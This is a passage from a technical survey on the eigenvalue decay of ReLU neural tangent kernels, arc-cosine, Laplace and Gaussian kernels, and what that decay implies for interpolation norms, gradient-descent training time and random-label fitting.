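The functions κ₀ and κ₁ are called arc-cosine functions because θ = arccos u. The term κ₁(u) comes from the output weights vⱼ, and uκ₀(u) comes from the hidden weights wⱼ.

The kink comes from κ₀. A random unit is active for exactly one of the two inputs with probability θ/π, so κ₀ falls away from 1 in proportion to the angle. A smooth kernel would fall in proportion to the square of the angle. Now let t = 1 − u, which is about θ²/2 for small angles. Then

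κ₀(1 − t) = 1 − (√2/π) t^(1/2) + …

κ₁(1 − t) = 1 − t + (2√2/(3π)) t^(3/2) + …

The NTK therefore contains a term of order t^(1/2). On the sphere, |x − z|² = 2t, so this term is proportional to the distance between the inputs. Dividing the kernel by 2, its value at coinciding inputs, gives approximately 1 − |x − z|/(2π) for nearby inputs. The Laplace kernel has the same form for nearby inputs, approximately 1 − c|x − z|.

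### From the kink to the eigenvalues

Bietti and Bach prove a theorem that turns such expansions into eigenvalue rates. Let the kernel be κ(u) on the unit sphere in d dimensions, under uniform data, and let κ be infinitely differentiable for u strictly between −1 and 1. Suppose that near the two endpoints

κ(1 − t) = a polynomial in t + c₁t^ν + smaller terms

κ(−1 + t) = a polynomial in t + c₋₁t^ν + smaller terms

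where ν is positive and not a whole number, and that these expansions can be differentiated term by term. Then, for a constant C that depends only on d and ν, the eigenvalue of degree k behaves for large k like

(c₁ + c₋₁) C k^(−d−2ν+1) if k is even

(c₁ − c₋₁) C k^(−d−2ν+1) if k is odd

If the factor in brackets is zero, the eigenvalues of that parity fall faster than this. If κ is infinitely differentiable at the endpoints as well, no such ν exists and all eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. Whole-number powers of t don't affect the rate because a polynomial of degree p has no component along harmonics of degree above p.

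A rough calculation gives the same exponent. A harmonic of degree k varies over angles of about 1/k. At such angles t is of order 1/k², so the term t^ν is of order k^(−2ν). The inputs within that angle of x cover a fraction of the sphere of order k^(−(d−1)). Multiplying the two gives k^(−d−2ν+1).

The proof starts with integration by parts, as on the circle. The Legendre polynomial Pₖ satisfies

(1 − t²)Pₖ″ − (d − 1)tPₖ′ + k(k + d − 2)Pₖ = 0

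where t is temporarily the cosine itself. Solving for Pₖ, substituting into the Funk–Hecke integral and integrating by parts twice gains a factor 1/(k(k + d − 2)). It also replaces κ by a combination of its first two derivatives, which lowers the exponent ν at the endpoints by one. Repeating this until the boundary terms no longer vanish yields an upper bound of order k^(−d−2ν+3), which is too large by a factor of k².

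To remove this factor, Bietti and Bach compute the eigenvalues of (1 − t²)^ν exactly. They are zero for odd k by symmetry, and for even k they are ratios of gamma functions that decay like k^(−d−2ν+1). The eigenvalues of t(1 − t²)^ν decay at the same rate for odd k and are zero for even k. Bietti and Bach then subtract multiples of such functions from κ to cancel every non-integer power up to and including ν + 1. The remainder has an exponent above ν + 1, so the weak bound is enough to show that its contribution is negligible.

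Applying the theorem to a given kernel only requires finding the first non-integer power of t:

| Kernel on the sphere | First non-integer power | Decay by degree k | Decay by index i |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU NTK | t^(1/2) | k^(−d) | i^(−(m+1)/m) |
| Laplace | t^(1/2) | k^(−d) | i^(−(m+1)/m) |
| ReLU network, only last layer trained | t^(3/2) | k^(−d−2) | i^(−(m+3)/m) |
| exp(−c\|x − z\|^γ), with γ between 0 and 2 | t^(γ/2) | k^(−d−γ+1) | i^(−(m+γ)/m) |
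| Gaussian | none | faster than any power | faster than any power |

The last column uses the fact that k grows as i^(1/m), with m = d − 1. If only the last layer is trained, the kernel is κ₁ alone and its eigenvalues fall faster, because the derivatives with respect to the output weights contain the ReLU function, which is continuous. The derivatives with respect to the hidden weights contain the slope of the ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1. In ten dimensions, the exponent α by index is 1.33 for the last-layer kernel and 1.11 for the NTK.

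On the circle, the term −c|x − z| gives the Laplace kernel an eigenvalue of about c/(πk²). With c = 1 this is the 0.003 at k = 10 mentioned earlier, against 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the Gaussian kernel of width 1. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, derives the eigenvalues of the two-layer NTK exactly when the hidden units also have trainable biases, which are constants added to wⱼᵀx. They are

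(k² + 3)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards

1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards

The kernel in this calculation equals 3/2 when its two inputs are the same. If we rescale it so that this value is 1, its eigenvalue at k = 10 is about 0.0007, which is a quarter of the Laplace kernel's but more than ten thousand times the Gaussian kernel's. About 520 of the rescaled kernel's eigenvalues exceed 10⁻⁶, compared with about 1,130 for the Laplace kernel and 17 for the Gaussian.

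### Why a two-layer network needs biases

For the two-layer NTK without biases, κ₀ is about (√2/π)t^(1/2) near u = −1, and multiplying by u gives about −(√2/π)t^(1/2). The coefficient is the same at u = 1, so c₁ = c₋₁ and the leading term cancels for odd k. In fact, the eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 upwards are exactly zero.

A two-layer ReLU network without biases can't represent harmonics of odd degree above 1, whatever its weights. On the circle, for instance, it can't fit cos 3θ. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) explain this in *Beyond ReLU* by splitting the activation function into two parts, max(a, 0) = a/2 + |a|/2. The network is therefore a linear function plus an even one, which takes the same value at x and −x. Harmonics of odd degree change sign between x and −x, so the even function can't contribute to them, and the linear function contributes only degree 1.

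Trainable biases remove the restriction, even if they start at zero. Their derivatives add another κ₀(u) to the kernel, which becomes (u + 1)κ₀(u) + κ₁(u). Near u = −1, the factor u + 1 equals t, so the t^(1/2) term becomes t^(3/2). That leaves only the kink at u = 1, which contributes equally to even and odd degrees. In Kalvankar's formulas, the odd eigenvalues from k = 3 upwards come entirely from the biases, which leave the even eigenvalues from k = 2 upwards unchanged.

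### What extra layers change

For a ReLU network with L layers, the kernel follows from a recursion. Set h₁(u) = K₁(u) = u and then, for ℓ = 2, …, L,

h_ℓ(u) = κ₁(h_(ℓ−1)(u))

K_ℓ(u) = K_(ℓ−1)(u) κ₀(h_(ℓ−1)(u)) + h_ℓ(u)

K_L is the NTK of the whole network, and h_L is the kernel for training only its last layer. Setting L = 2 gives the formula for the two-layer network.

To see what happens to the kink, start with h. Near u = 1, κ₁ sends 1 − t to 1 − t plus a multiple of t^(3/2). The next layer therefore receives the same t, up to smaller terms, and adds the same multiple of t^(3/2) again:

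h_L(1 − t) = 1 − t + (L − 1)(2√2/(3π)) t^(3/2) + …

In the second line of the recursion, K_(ℓ−1) equals ℓ − 1 at u = 1, so multiplying it by κ₀ subtracts a further (ℓ − 1)(√2/π)t^(1/2). Adding these contributions over the layers gives

K_L(1 − t) = L − (L(L − 1)/2)(√2/π) t^(1/2) + …

No layer introduces a lower power of t, so the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d) at every depth and only the constant changes. If we divide the kernel by L so that it equals 1 when the inputs coincide, it becomes 1 − ((L − 1)/(2π))|x − z| near the kink. A Laplace kernel with c = (L − 1)/(2π) has the same kink, and this c is about 0.16 for two layers, 0.8 for six and 1.4 for ten. Since the eigenvalues of the rescaled kernel add up to 1 at every depth, adding layers moves some of this total from low frequencies to high ones.

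Depth also removes the parity restriction, even without biases, because the coefficient at u = −1 shrinks while the one at u = 1 grows. In a three-layer network without biases, these coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 6, so at large k the even eigenvalues are 7/5 times what the odd ones would be at the same frequency.

### The same functions as the Laplace kernel

Two kernels on the sphere have the same native space if their eigenvalues are within constant factors of each other. Geifman and colleagues used this to prove that the two-layer NTK with biases and the Laplace kernel have the same native space. For three or more layers, they proved only that the eigenvalues fall no faster than k^(−d), which left open whether deeper networks have a larger space.

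Chen and Xu ruled this out by a different method in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020), at about the same time as Bietti and Bach. They write each kernel as a power series Σₙ bₙuⁿ, which defines a valid kernel on the sphere in every dimension if all the coefficients are non-negative. They use the theorem that one kernel's native space lies inside another's exactly when subtracting the first kernel from some multiple of the second gives a valid kernel. So to show that the NTK's native space lies inside the Laplace kernel's, they only need to check that each NTK coefficient is at most a fixed constant times the corresponding Laplace coefficient.

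The recursion makes exact NTK coefficients impractical to calculate, but their rate of decay depends only on how the function behaves for complex u near its singularities at u = 1 and u = −1. A square-root singularity gives coefficients of order n^(−3/2). The Laplace coefficients have exactly this order and the NTK coefficients have at most this order, so the Laplace kernel's native space contains the NTK's. Geifman and colleagues proved the reverse inclusion, so the two spaces are equal at every depth. Chen and Xu also prove that among the kernels exp(−|x − z|^γ/σ) with γ below 2, a smaller γ gives a native space at least as large, so some standard kernels admit rougher functions than the NTK.

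Kernels with equal native spaces can still differ. A function's norms under the two kernels can differ by a constant factor that depends on the depth and on c, and the kernels' interpolants of the same data can differ too. The kernels differ more away from the sphere, because the Laplace kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs, while the NTK also depends on their lengths.

Geifman and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues of a six-layer NTK numerically. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope against frequency was −1.94 on the circle and −2.75 on the ordinary sphere, compared with theoretical predictions of −2 and −3. The Laplace kernel had the same measured slopes. The gap on the sphere is probably due to the limited range of frequencies, since the slope approaches −3 slowly. For the distance |x − z|, which produces the kink, the magnitudes of the eigenvalues on the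 ordinary sphere are proportional to 1/((2k − 1)(2k + 1)(2k + 3)). The slope of this formula is −2.79 at k = 5 and −2.93 at k = 20.

Bietti and Bach tested the role of depth on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained kernel ridge regression on 50,000 images, chose the ridge using another 10,000, and averaged the test accuracy over five random splits:

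| Layers | MNIST, NTK | MNIST, last layer only | Fashion-MNIST, NTK | Fashion-MNIST, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.49% | 98.60% | 90.65% | 90.75% |
| 3 | 98.53% | 98.67% | 90.62% | 90.87% |
| 4 | 98.49% | 98.66% | 90.55% | 90.89% |
| 5 | 98.46% | 98.65% | 90.50% | 90.88% |

The Laplace kernel with c = 1 reached 98.39% and 90.38%. Depth changes the accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points in any column, which fits the theory. But this is a weak test, because a tuned ridge can hide differences between kernels and these datasets leave little room for improvement. Bietti and Bach attribute the slightly lower accuracy of some two-layer kernels to the missing odd frequencies.

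Depth can even make predictions worse when the number of units is limited. In a synthetic experiment on the sphere in four dimensions, Bietti and Bach replaced the infinitely wide last-layer kernel with about √n random units. The two-layer version predicted better than a three-layer one, although it had fewer weights. They conclude that the kernel approximation can't explain the benefits of depth in fully connected networks. Other theories attribute those benefits to features learned during training. Their results don't rule out a benefit from depth in the kernels of other architectures, such as convolutional networks.

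### The activation function sets the rate

Depth has so little effect because κ₁ has slope 1 at u = 1 and so leaves t unchanged to first order. Other activation functions give different decay rates, and for some of them the rate depends on depth.

Holzmüller and Schölpple treat activation functions that are smooth everywhere except possibly at zero. They define the smoothness s as the order of the first derivative that jumps there, counting the function itself as order 0. ReLU has s = 1, and max(a, 0)^s has smoothness s. For networks with trainable biases they prove that, if s is finite and at least 1, the eigenvalues of the NTK fall as k^(−d−2s+2) at every depth. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, had obtained this rate for powers of the ReLU and shown that the native space is that of a Matérn kernel with smoothness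 s − 1/2. With s = 1 this is the Laplace kernel. (Their table of rates assigns the two-layer NTK without biases the wrong parity. For ReLU it is the even frequencies that survive, as Kalvankar's formulas confirm.)

Some variants of the ReLU give the same rate of decay. The SELU function, for example, replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve, but its slope still jumps at zero, so s = 1. The ELU function with its standard setting has a continuous slope and a jump in the second derivative, so s = 2 and the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2). In a two-layer network without biases, the even and odd parts of the activation function act separately. The even part of SELU has s = 1 and the odd part has s = 2, so the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d) at even frequencies and as k^(−d−2) at odd ones.

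Infinitely smooth activation functions, such as tanh, the sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), give eigenvalues that fall faster than any power law. A wide network can therefore have a kernel whose eigenvalues decay more like the Gaussian kernel's than the Laplace kernel's. Slow decay comes from the ReLU's corner and isn't a general property of neural networks. The theorem doesn't imply near-exponential decay, since a sequence can fall faster than every power law but slower than an exponential.

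If the activation function is a polynomial of degree p, a network with L layers can only produce polynomials of degree up to p^(L−1), and every eigenvalue beyond that degree is zero. With p = 2, three layers reach degree 4 and five layers reach degree 16. For these activations, depth makes the native space much larger, but the space remains finite-dimensional.

The step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, shows the opposite extreme. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so hidden weights receive no gradient and only the last-layer kernel is meaningful. That kernel is κ₀ applied L − 1 times. Applying κ₀ once produces a term in t^(1/2), applying it again takes the square root of that term, and so on, so Bietti and Bach find

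ν = 1/2^(L−1)

When the eigenvalues are ordered by index, their decay exponent is α = 1 + 2^(2−L)/m for a network with L layers. On the ordinary sphere, where m = 2, α is 1.5 for two layers, 1.25 for three and about 1.06 for five, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. Depth therefore makes these kernels rougher and enlarges their native space, but Bietti and Bach point out that networks with step activations are hard to train beyond the last layer.

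Changing the activation function is thus a way to design the kernel of a wide network, including one intended to make interpolation harmless.

### Beyond uniform data on the sphere

Real inputs aren't spread uniformly over a sphere, and a different distribution changes the eigenfunctions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* that the exponent stays the same for ReLU networks of any depth on general regions of d-dimensional space, under mild conditions on the distribution. The eigenvalues fall as i^(−(d+1)/d). The exponent is again (m + 1)/m, with m = d because the data fill a d-dimensional region.

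Their argument transfers the problem to a sphere. Appending a constant 1 to the input turns the first layer's biases into ordinary weights. Since a ReLU unit's output scales with the length of its input, rescaling each extended input to unit length only multiplies the kernel by a factor. This has the same effect as reweighting the data, which does not change the eigenvalues' decay rate if the weights lie between two positive constants.

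The rescaled inputs cover only part of the sphere. The data density is zero on the rest, so this comparison gives an upper bound on the eigenvalues but no lower bound. Li and colleagues obtain a lower bound by proving that restricting a kernel on the sphere to part of it preserves the decay rate, provided that the rate is regular enough, as power laws are. Harold Widom proved a similar result for the torus in 1963.

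A more recent result needs even weaker assumptions about the data. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) consider the two-layer ReLU NTK with random initial biases on a bounded region. They obtain the exact exponent (m + 1)/m if the density is bounded above everywhere and stays above a positive constant on one small ball. The data can therefore be sparse or absent elsewhere. But the distribution must have a density on the region, so the result doesn't cover data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface.

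These results describe infinitely wide networks with a fixed input dimension. The NTK of a finite network has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the network has weights, so its power law must eventually stop. Kalvankar shows that on the circle, for any fixed set of low frequencies, a finite width q changes the kernel at the start of training by an amount of order 1/√q. This error is additive, so it can be small relative to the first few eigenvalues but much larger than those at high frequencies.

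The whole spectrum can have a different shape when the input dimension also grows. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, study the hidden-layer part of the kernel matrix for random inputs, with the width growing in proportion to the input dimension d and the number of samples in proportion to d². They calculate the limiting proportion of eigenvalues in each range, rather than a rate of decay in i. The limiting distribution combines the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues of covariance matrices estimated from pure noise, with a second distribution that depends on the activation function. Their proof requires the activation function to have a continuous slope, which excludes the ReLU.

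## What can each kernel fit, and how much norm and training does it take?

In exact arithmetic, the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a ReLU network with biases can all fit any labels at distinct inputs on the sphere. They differ in the native-space norm and training time the fit requires, and the eigenvalues largely determine both.

### A limit on every coefficient

Write a function in the native space as f = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ. Its squared norm, Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ, is a sum of non-negative terms, so no single term can exceed the total. Therefore

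|aᵢ| ≤ √λᵢ ‖f‖

For the Gaussian kernel, Belkin combines this with the near-exponential bound on λᵢ to show that the coefficients of f must also fall near-exponentially, whatever the data distribution. On the training set, the aᵢ are coefficients in the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. We can compute them from the labels to see whether a function of moderate norm could have produced those labels.

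On the circle, a function with norm 1 under the Gaussian kernel (w = 1) has a coefficient of at most 0.0002 at frequency 10. Under the Laplace kernel (c = 1), the maximum is 0.056.

### How many labels can a ball of functions fit?

The fat-shattering dimension measures how many arbitrarily labelled points a class of functions can fit with a given margin γ. The class γ-shatters the points x₁, …, x_N if there are thresholds s₁, …, s_N such that, for every choice of N signs, some function in the class is above sᵢ + γ at each xᵢ with a plus sign and below sᵢ − γ at each xᵢ with a minus sign. The fat-shattering dimension V_γ is the largest number of points the class can γ-shatter. Without the margin, even a tiny ball in the native space would shatter any number of points, because scaling an interpolant down doesn't change its signs.

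For the ball of functions with norm below R under a Gaussian kernel, Belkin proves that V_γ is at most of order

log^d(R/γ)

The proof reuses the grid from the eigenvalue bound. Interpolating f at n grid points, with n of order log^d(R/γ), gives a function g that differs from f by less than γ everywhere. If the ball γ-shatters N points, the interpolants g still fall on the correct side of every threshold, so they produce all 2^N sign patterns.

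But the interpolants form an n-dimensional space. If N were larger than n, there would be weights u₁, …, u_N, not all zero, with Σᵢ uᵢg(xᵢ) = 0 for every interpolant g. Then Σᵢ uᵢ(g(xᵢ) − sᵢ) would be the same for every g. Yet this sum is positive for an interpolant whose differences g(xᵢ) − sᵢ have the same signs as the uᵢ, and negative for one whose differences have the opposite signs. This is a contradiction, so N is at most n.

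Belkin compares this with an older bound of order R²/γ², which holds for a broad class of kernels in any dimension. With R/γ = 1,000 and all constants set to 1, the older bound allows a million points, while the new one allows only 330 in three dimensions. In ten dimensions, the new bound allows about 250 million, so the older one is tighter.

### The norm needed to fit noise

Suppose the labels are 1 or −1 and even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability p > 0. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, prove that fitting such labels with a Gaussian kernel requires a norm of at least

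A exp(B n^(1/d))

with high probability, for some positive constants A and B. The fit must have a margin, meaning that yᵢh(xᵢ) ≥ t for some fixed t > 0. An interpolant satisfies this with t = 1.

To see why, define a loss that is t where h has the wrong sign, zero where yh(x) is at least t, and between zero and t where yh(x) is positive but less than t. The training loss of h is then zero, but its expected loss on new data is at least tp. By a standard theorem, with high probability the two losses differ by at most C₁γ + C₂√(V_γ/n) for every function in the ball of radius R. If h is in the ball, this bound must therefore be at least tp. With γ = tp/(2C₁), this means V_γ must be at least proportional to n. Since V_γ is at most of order log^d(R/γ), R must grow at least as fast as exp(B n^(1/d)).

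The theorem requires the margin only on a fixed fraction of the training points, but the published proof assumes zero training loss, which requires the margin on every point. The argument still works if the fraction of points without the margin is less than p.

For regression, the kernel matrix gives the same growth more directly. The minimum-norm interpolant has squared norm yᵀKₙ⁻¹y. Independent label noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of Kₙ to the expected value. Under the Gaussian kernel the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order n exp(−C n^(1/d)), so its reciprocal alone grows near-exponentially. For evenly spaced points on the circle and σ² = 1, the noise adds:

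| Number of points | Squared norm, Laplace (c = 1) | Squared norm, Gaussian (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 150 |
| 21 | 72 | 2.4 million |
| 41 | 270 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

The Laplace column grows roughly as n². More generally, if λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) and the inputs are evenly spread, the eigenvalues of Kₙ are roughly n i^(−α), and the sum of their reciprocals is of order n^α.

Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, proves a matching lower bound for random inputs. Yang measures the interpolant's squared error as Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ^s, with 0 ≤ s < 1, which approaches the squared native norm as s approaches 1. If Σᵢ λᵢ^r φᵢ(x)² is bounded for every r > 1/α, as it is for uniform data on the sphere, this error grows at least as fast as n^(sα), up to an arbitrarily small power of n.

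For ReLU networks, the norm needed to fit any labels of 1 and −1 to random inputs typically grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs, n. Suppose the training inputs lie on the unit sphere and are at least ρ apart. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix of a wide enough two-layer network is then at least of order ρ², up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the labels therefore takes a squared norm of at most about n/ρ². For random inputs on a sphere of dimension m, the closest pair is typically about n^(−2/m) apart, so this bound is about n^(1+4/m).

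### Why bounds based on the norm fail

Most generalisation bounds for kernel methods limit the gap between training and test error to something of the form

C₁ + C₂ ‖f‖^a/n^b

with a and b positive. If the norm grows near-exponentially, the bound goes to infinity as data accumulate. A bound that depends only on the logarithm of the norm does better, but still not well enough. Belkin derives one of order log^(d/2)(nR)/√n. If R = exp(B n^(1/d)), then log^(d/2) R is proportional to √n, so the bound no longer shrinks as n grows.

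The Laplace kernel has the same problem. A common generalisation bound is proportional to ‖f‖/√n. When K(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues of Kₙ average 1, so their reciprocals average at least 1, and label noise of variance σ² adds at least σ²n to the expected value of ‖f‖². For every such kernel, ‖f‖/√n therefore stays at about σ or above, however slowly the eigenvalues decay.

Because real labels may contain no noise, Belkin and colleagues added known amounts of it and measured the effect on the norm. When they fitted a Gaussian kernel to two well-separated synthetic classes in 50 dimensions, corrupting 1% of the labels increased the norm more than tenfold, although the test error stayed close to the best possible. On the MNIST digits, 1% noise also raised the norm substantially. On TIMIT, a set of speech recordings whose labels are already noisy, even 10% extra noise changed the norm little.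 Noise-free labels wouldn't keep the norm bounded either, because a class label jumps at the boundary between classes and a function with a jump isn't in the native space.

A predictor can generalise well even when a bound on its error fails. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) examines a high-dimensional kernel setting in which the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolant vanishes as data grow. It finds that the worst gap between training and test error over the whole norm ball still grows without limit, because the ball contains functions far worse than this interpolant. Among only the interpolating functions in the ball, the worst gap approaches a constant.

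### Training time for each frequency

Gradient descent, unlike a direct solution of the linear equations, fits some components of the labels much sooner than others. Let u be the list of current predictions at the training inputs. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes it to

u − η (Kₙ/n)(u − y)

Along an eigenvector of Kₙ/n with eigenvalue λᵢ, the error is multiplied by 1 − ηλᵢ at each step, so after t steps a fraction (1 − ηλᵢ)^t of it remains. The step size must stay below 2/λ₁, or the error along the leading eigenvector would not shrink. With η = 1/λ₁, reducing the error along eigenvector i to 5% takes about 3λ₁/λᵢ steps. On the circle this gives:

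| Frequency | Steps, Laplace (c = 1) | Steps, Gaussian (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 700 |
| 10 | 320 | 23 million |
| 20 | 1,300 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Geifman and colleagues point out that, on the sphere in d dimensions, fitting a harmonic of frequency k takes about k^d training steps with the Laplace kernel or the ReLU NTK, and exponentially many with the Gaussian kernel. Even k^d steps can be slow, since in ten dimensions doubling the frequency multiplies the training time by about 1,000.

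*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that sufficiently wide ReLU networks also learn each component at a rate set by its NTK eigenvalue. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) tested the prediction on networks of finite width. They trained each network on a single harmonic and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. On the circle, theory predicts that the number of epochs grows as k² for a harmonic of frequency k. The measured exponents were 1.94 for a two-layer network with biases, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers and 2.11 for a residual network with ten. On the ordinary sphere, where the prediction is k³, they were 2.87 for two layers and 3.13 for the residual network. These are simple targets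 on symmetric data, but the results agree with the theory even for networks much narrower than it requires.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that with infinitely smooth activation functions, the gap in training time between low and high frequencies becomes exponential, so high frequencies are prohibitively slow to learn in the kernel regime.

*Diving into the shallows* (Ma and Belkin, 2017) illustrates what this means for classification with a function that jumps between 1 on half of the circle and −1 on the other half. The function contains only odd frequencies k, with amplitudes 4/(πk). The kernel is close to a Gaussian and has eigenvalues exp(−k²/2). After 100 steps, gradient descent has fitted frequency 1 and about two-thirds of frequency 3. After a million steps, it has fitted frequencies 1, 3 and 5, and almost nothing else. The extra steps reduce the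 mean squared error only from 0.11 to 0.07. With the Laplace kernel, t steps fit frequencies up to about √t.

Velikanov and Yarotsky, in *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, work out the corresponding rate for wide two-layer ReLU networks in d dimensions. After time t, training has fitted roughly the components with eigenvalues above 1/t. The eigenvalues fall as i^(−(d+1)/d), so there are about t^(d/(d+1)) of these. For a target that equals 1 inside some region and 0 outside, the squared coefficients beyond index i add up to about i^(−1/d). The remaining loss therefore falls as

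t^(−1/(d+1))

Halving the loss takes 8 times as much training time in two dimensions and about 2,000 times as much in ten. If the eigenvalues instead fell as exp(−C i^(1/d)) and the coefficients stayed the same, the loss would fall only as 1/log t, so halving it would require squaring the training time.

These results seem to conflict with older theory, in which the best number of gradient steps is only n^θ for some θ below 1. Ma and Belkin attribute the difference to the older theory's assumption that the target lies in the range of some power of the integral operator T, which for a smooth kernel means that the target is infinitely differentiable. They doubt that the targets in real classification problems are so smooth. In their test on 10,000 MNIST images, the classification error was lowest after about 10,000 iterations, by which point gradient descent had used about as much computation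 as a direct solution.

### Steps needed to fit arbitrary labels

The fat-shattering bound also limits gradient descent on arbitrary labels. Suppose that training starts from f = 0, the labels are 1 and −1, and K(x, x) = 1. Each step adds a weighted sum of the functions K(·, xᵢ), which have norm 1. The weights are η/n times the current errors, whose root mean square never exceeds its initial value of 1. Each step therefore increases the norm by at most η, so the norm is at most ηt after t steps.

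To fit every possible labelling of n points with margin γ, the functions reachable in t steps must γ-shatter those points. Under a Gaussian kernel this requires n to be at most of order log^d(ηt/γ), and solving for t gives

t ≥ (γ/η) exp(c n^(1/d))

for some constant c > 0. (Belkin's paper prints the exponent as n²/d in one place and n^(2/d) in another, but neither follows from the fat-shattering bound.) Each step costs about n² operations, so the total is at least of order n² exp(c n^(1/d)), compared with n³ for solving the equations directly.

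### The random-label experiment

Random labels test these predictions because they contain as much high-frequency detail as the inputs allow. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones and trained ReLU networks on them without changing any settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the convolutional network Inception reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.8% test accuracy, which is about chance. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, training accuracy reached 95.2%. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor, about three according to Belkin and colleagues.

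The result rules out the explanation that such networks generalise because training can reach only a small, simple set of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that random labels should then have led to a high training error. Zhang and colleagues make the same point using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs on average. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so bounds based on it are not useful.

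Belkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with kernels. They counted the epochs needed to classify every training example correctly on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on TIMIT:

| Kernel and labels | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, original | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplace, random | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian, original | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian, random | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

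With the Laplace kernel, fitting random labels takes 1.3 to 2.6 times as many epochs as fitting the original ones, a ratio similar to that of the ReLU networks. (The paper's text gives "no more than twice", which is wrong for SVHN.) With the Gaussian kernel, it takes 44 times as many epochs on MNIST, 23 times on SVHN and 3 times on TIMIT. The ratio may be smaller on TIMIT because its original labels are already noisy.

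The Gaussian kernel would have needed even more epochs with standard stochastic gradient descent. Belkin and colleagues used EigenPro, which Ma and Belkin designed to offset fast eigenvalue decay, and it reduced the number of epochs in these experiments by a factor of 10 to 40. EigenPro estimates the leading eigenvectors (160 here) from a subsample and shrinks their eigenvalues to about the size of the next one. Gradient descent can then take longer steps, which speeds up learning in all the remaining directions without changing the final solution.

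Belkin and colleagues conjectured that the type of non-smoothness controls how easily a method can fit labels. Geifman and colleagues think the explanation is the eigenvalue decay that the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK share. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of decay, because Belkin and colleagues chose each kernel's width by cross-validation, and a narrower Gaussian would have fitted random labels faster. The theorem also can't predict the size of the gap, because for 60,000 MNIST images with d = 784 pixels each, n^(1/d) is only 1.01. The images probably lie near a set of much lower dimension, but Belkin leaves open how the bounds depend on that dimension.

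The Gaussian kernel can interpolate, although doing so with gradient descent is difficult. Solving the equations directly takes equally long whether the labels are real or random. On MNIST, Belkin and colleagues' direct solution had a mean squared training error of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Direct solving is limited in practice by the size of the dataset, since a million examples require about 10¹⁸ operations, and by rounding error, especially in low dimension. On the circle with w = 1, rounding makes the kernel matrix behave almost as if it had rank 35, so a direct solver can't reliably interpolate noisy labels at many more than 35 points.

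## Which kernel predicts better when labels are clean or a ridge is used?

Fast eigenvalue decay makes noisy labels hard to fit, but it helps when the labels are clean and the target is smooth. The Gaussian kernel then needs far fewer labels than the Laplace kernel or the NTK. When the labels are noisy, a well-chosen ridge removes most of the difference between the kernels, although the Gaussian kernel may need a ridge too small for a computer to handle.

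### Clean labels from a smooth function

For a target in the native space, Wendland's bound on the error of the Gaussian interpolant falls exponentially in 1/h, where h is the largest gap between sample points. For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, the error bound falls only as a power of h. Their native space on a set of dimension m consists of functions with τ = (m + 1)/2 derivatives, where τ can be a fraction. Kernels with such a space are called Sobolev kernels. *Escaping the native space of Sobolev kernels by interpolation* (Ehring, Vogel and Haasdonk, 2025) reviews the standard bounds, which are of order h^τ for the root-mean-square error and h^(τ−m/2) for the largest error, or √h in the case of the Laplace kernel.

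An example on the circle shows how much this matters. The target cos 3θ lies in both native spaces, and we interpolate it at n evenly spaced points. At these points the wave is indistinguishable from waves of frequency n − 3, n + 3 and so on. The minimum-norm interpolant mixes all of them in proportion to their eigenvalues, so the error depends on how small the later eigenvalues are relative to the one at frequency 3. In exact arithmetic, the root-mean-square error as a fraction of the target's size is:

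| Points | Laplace (c = 1) | Gaussian (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.27 | 0.0002 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 41 | 0.02 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |

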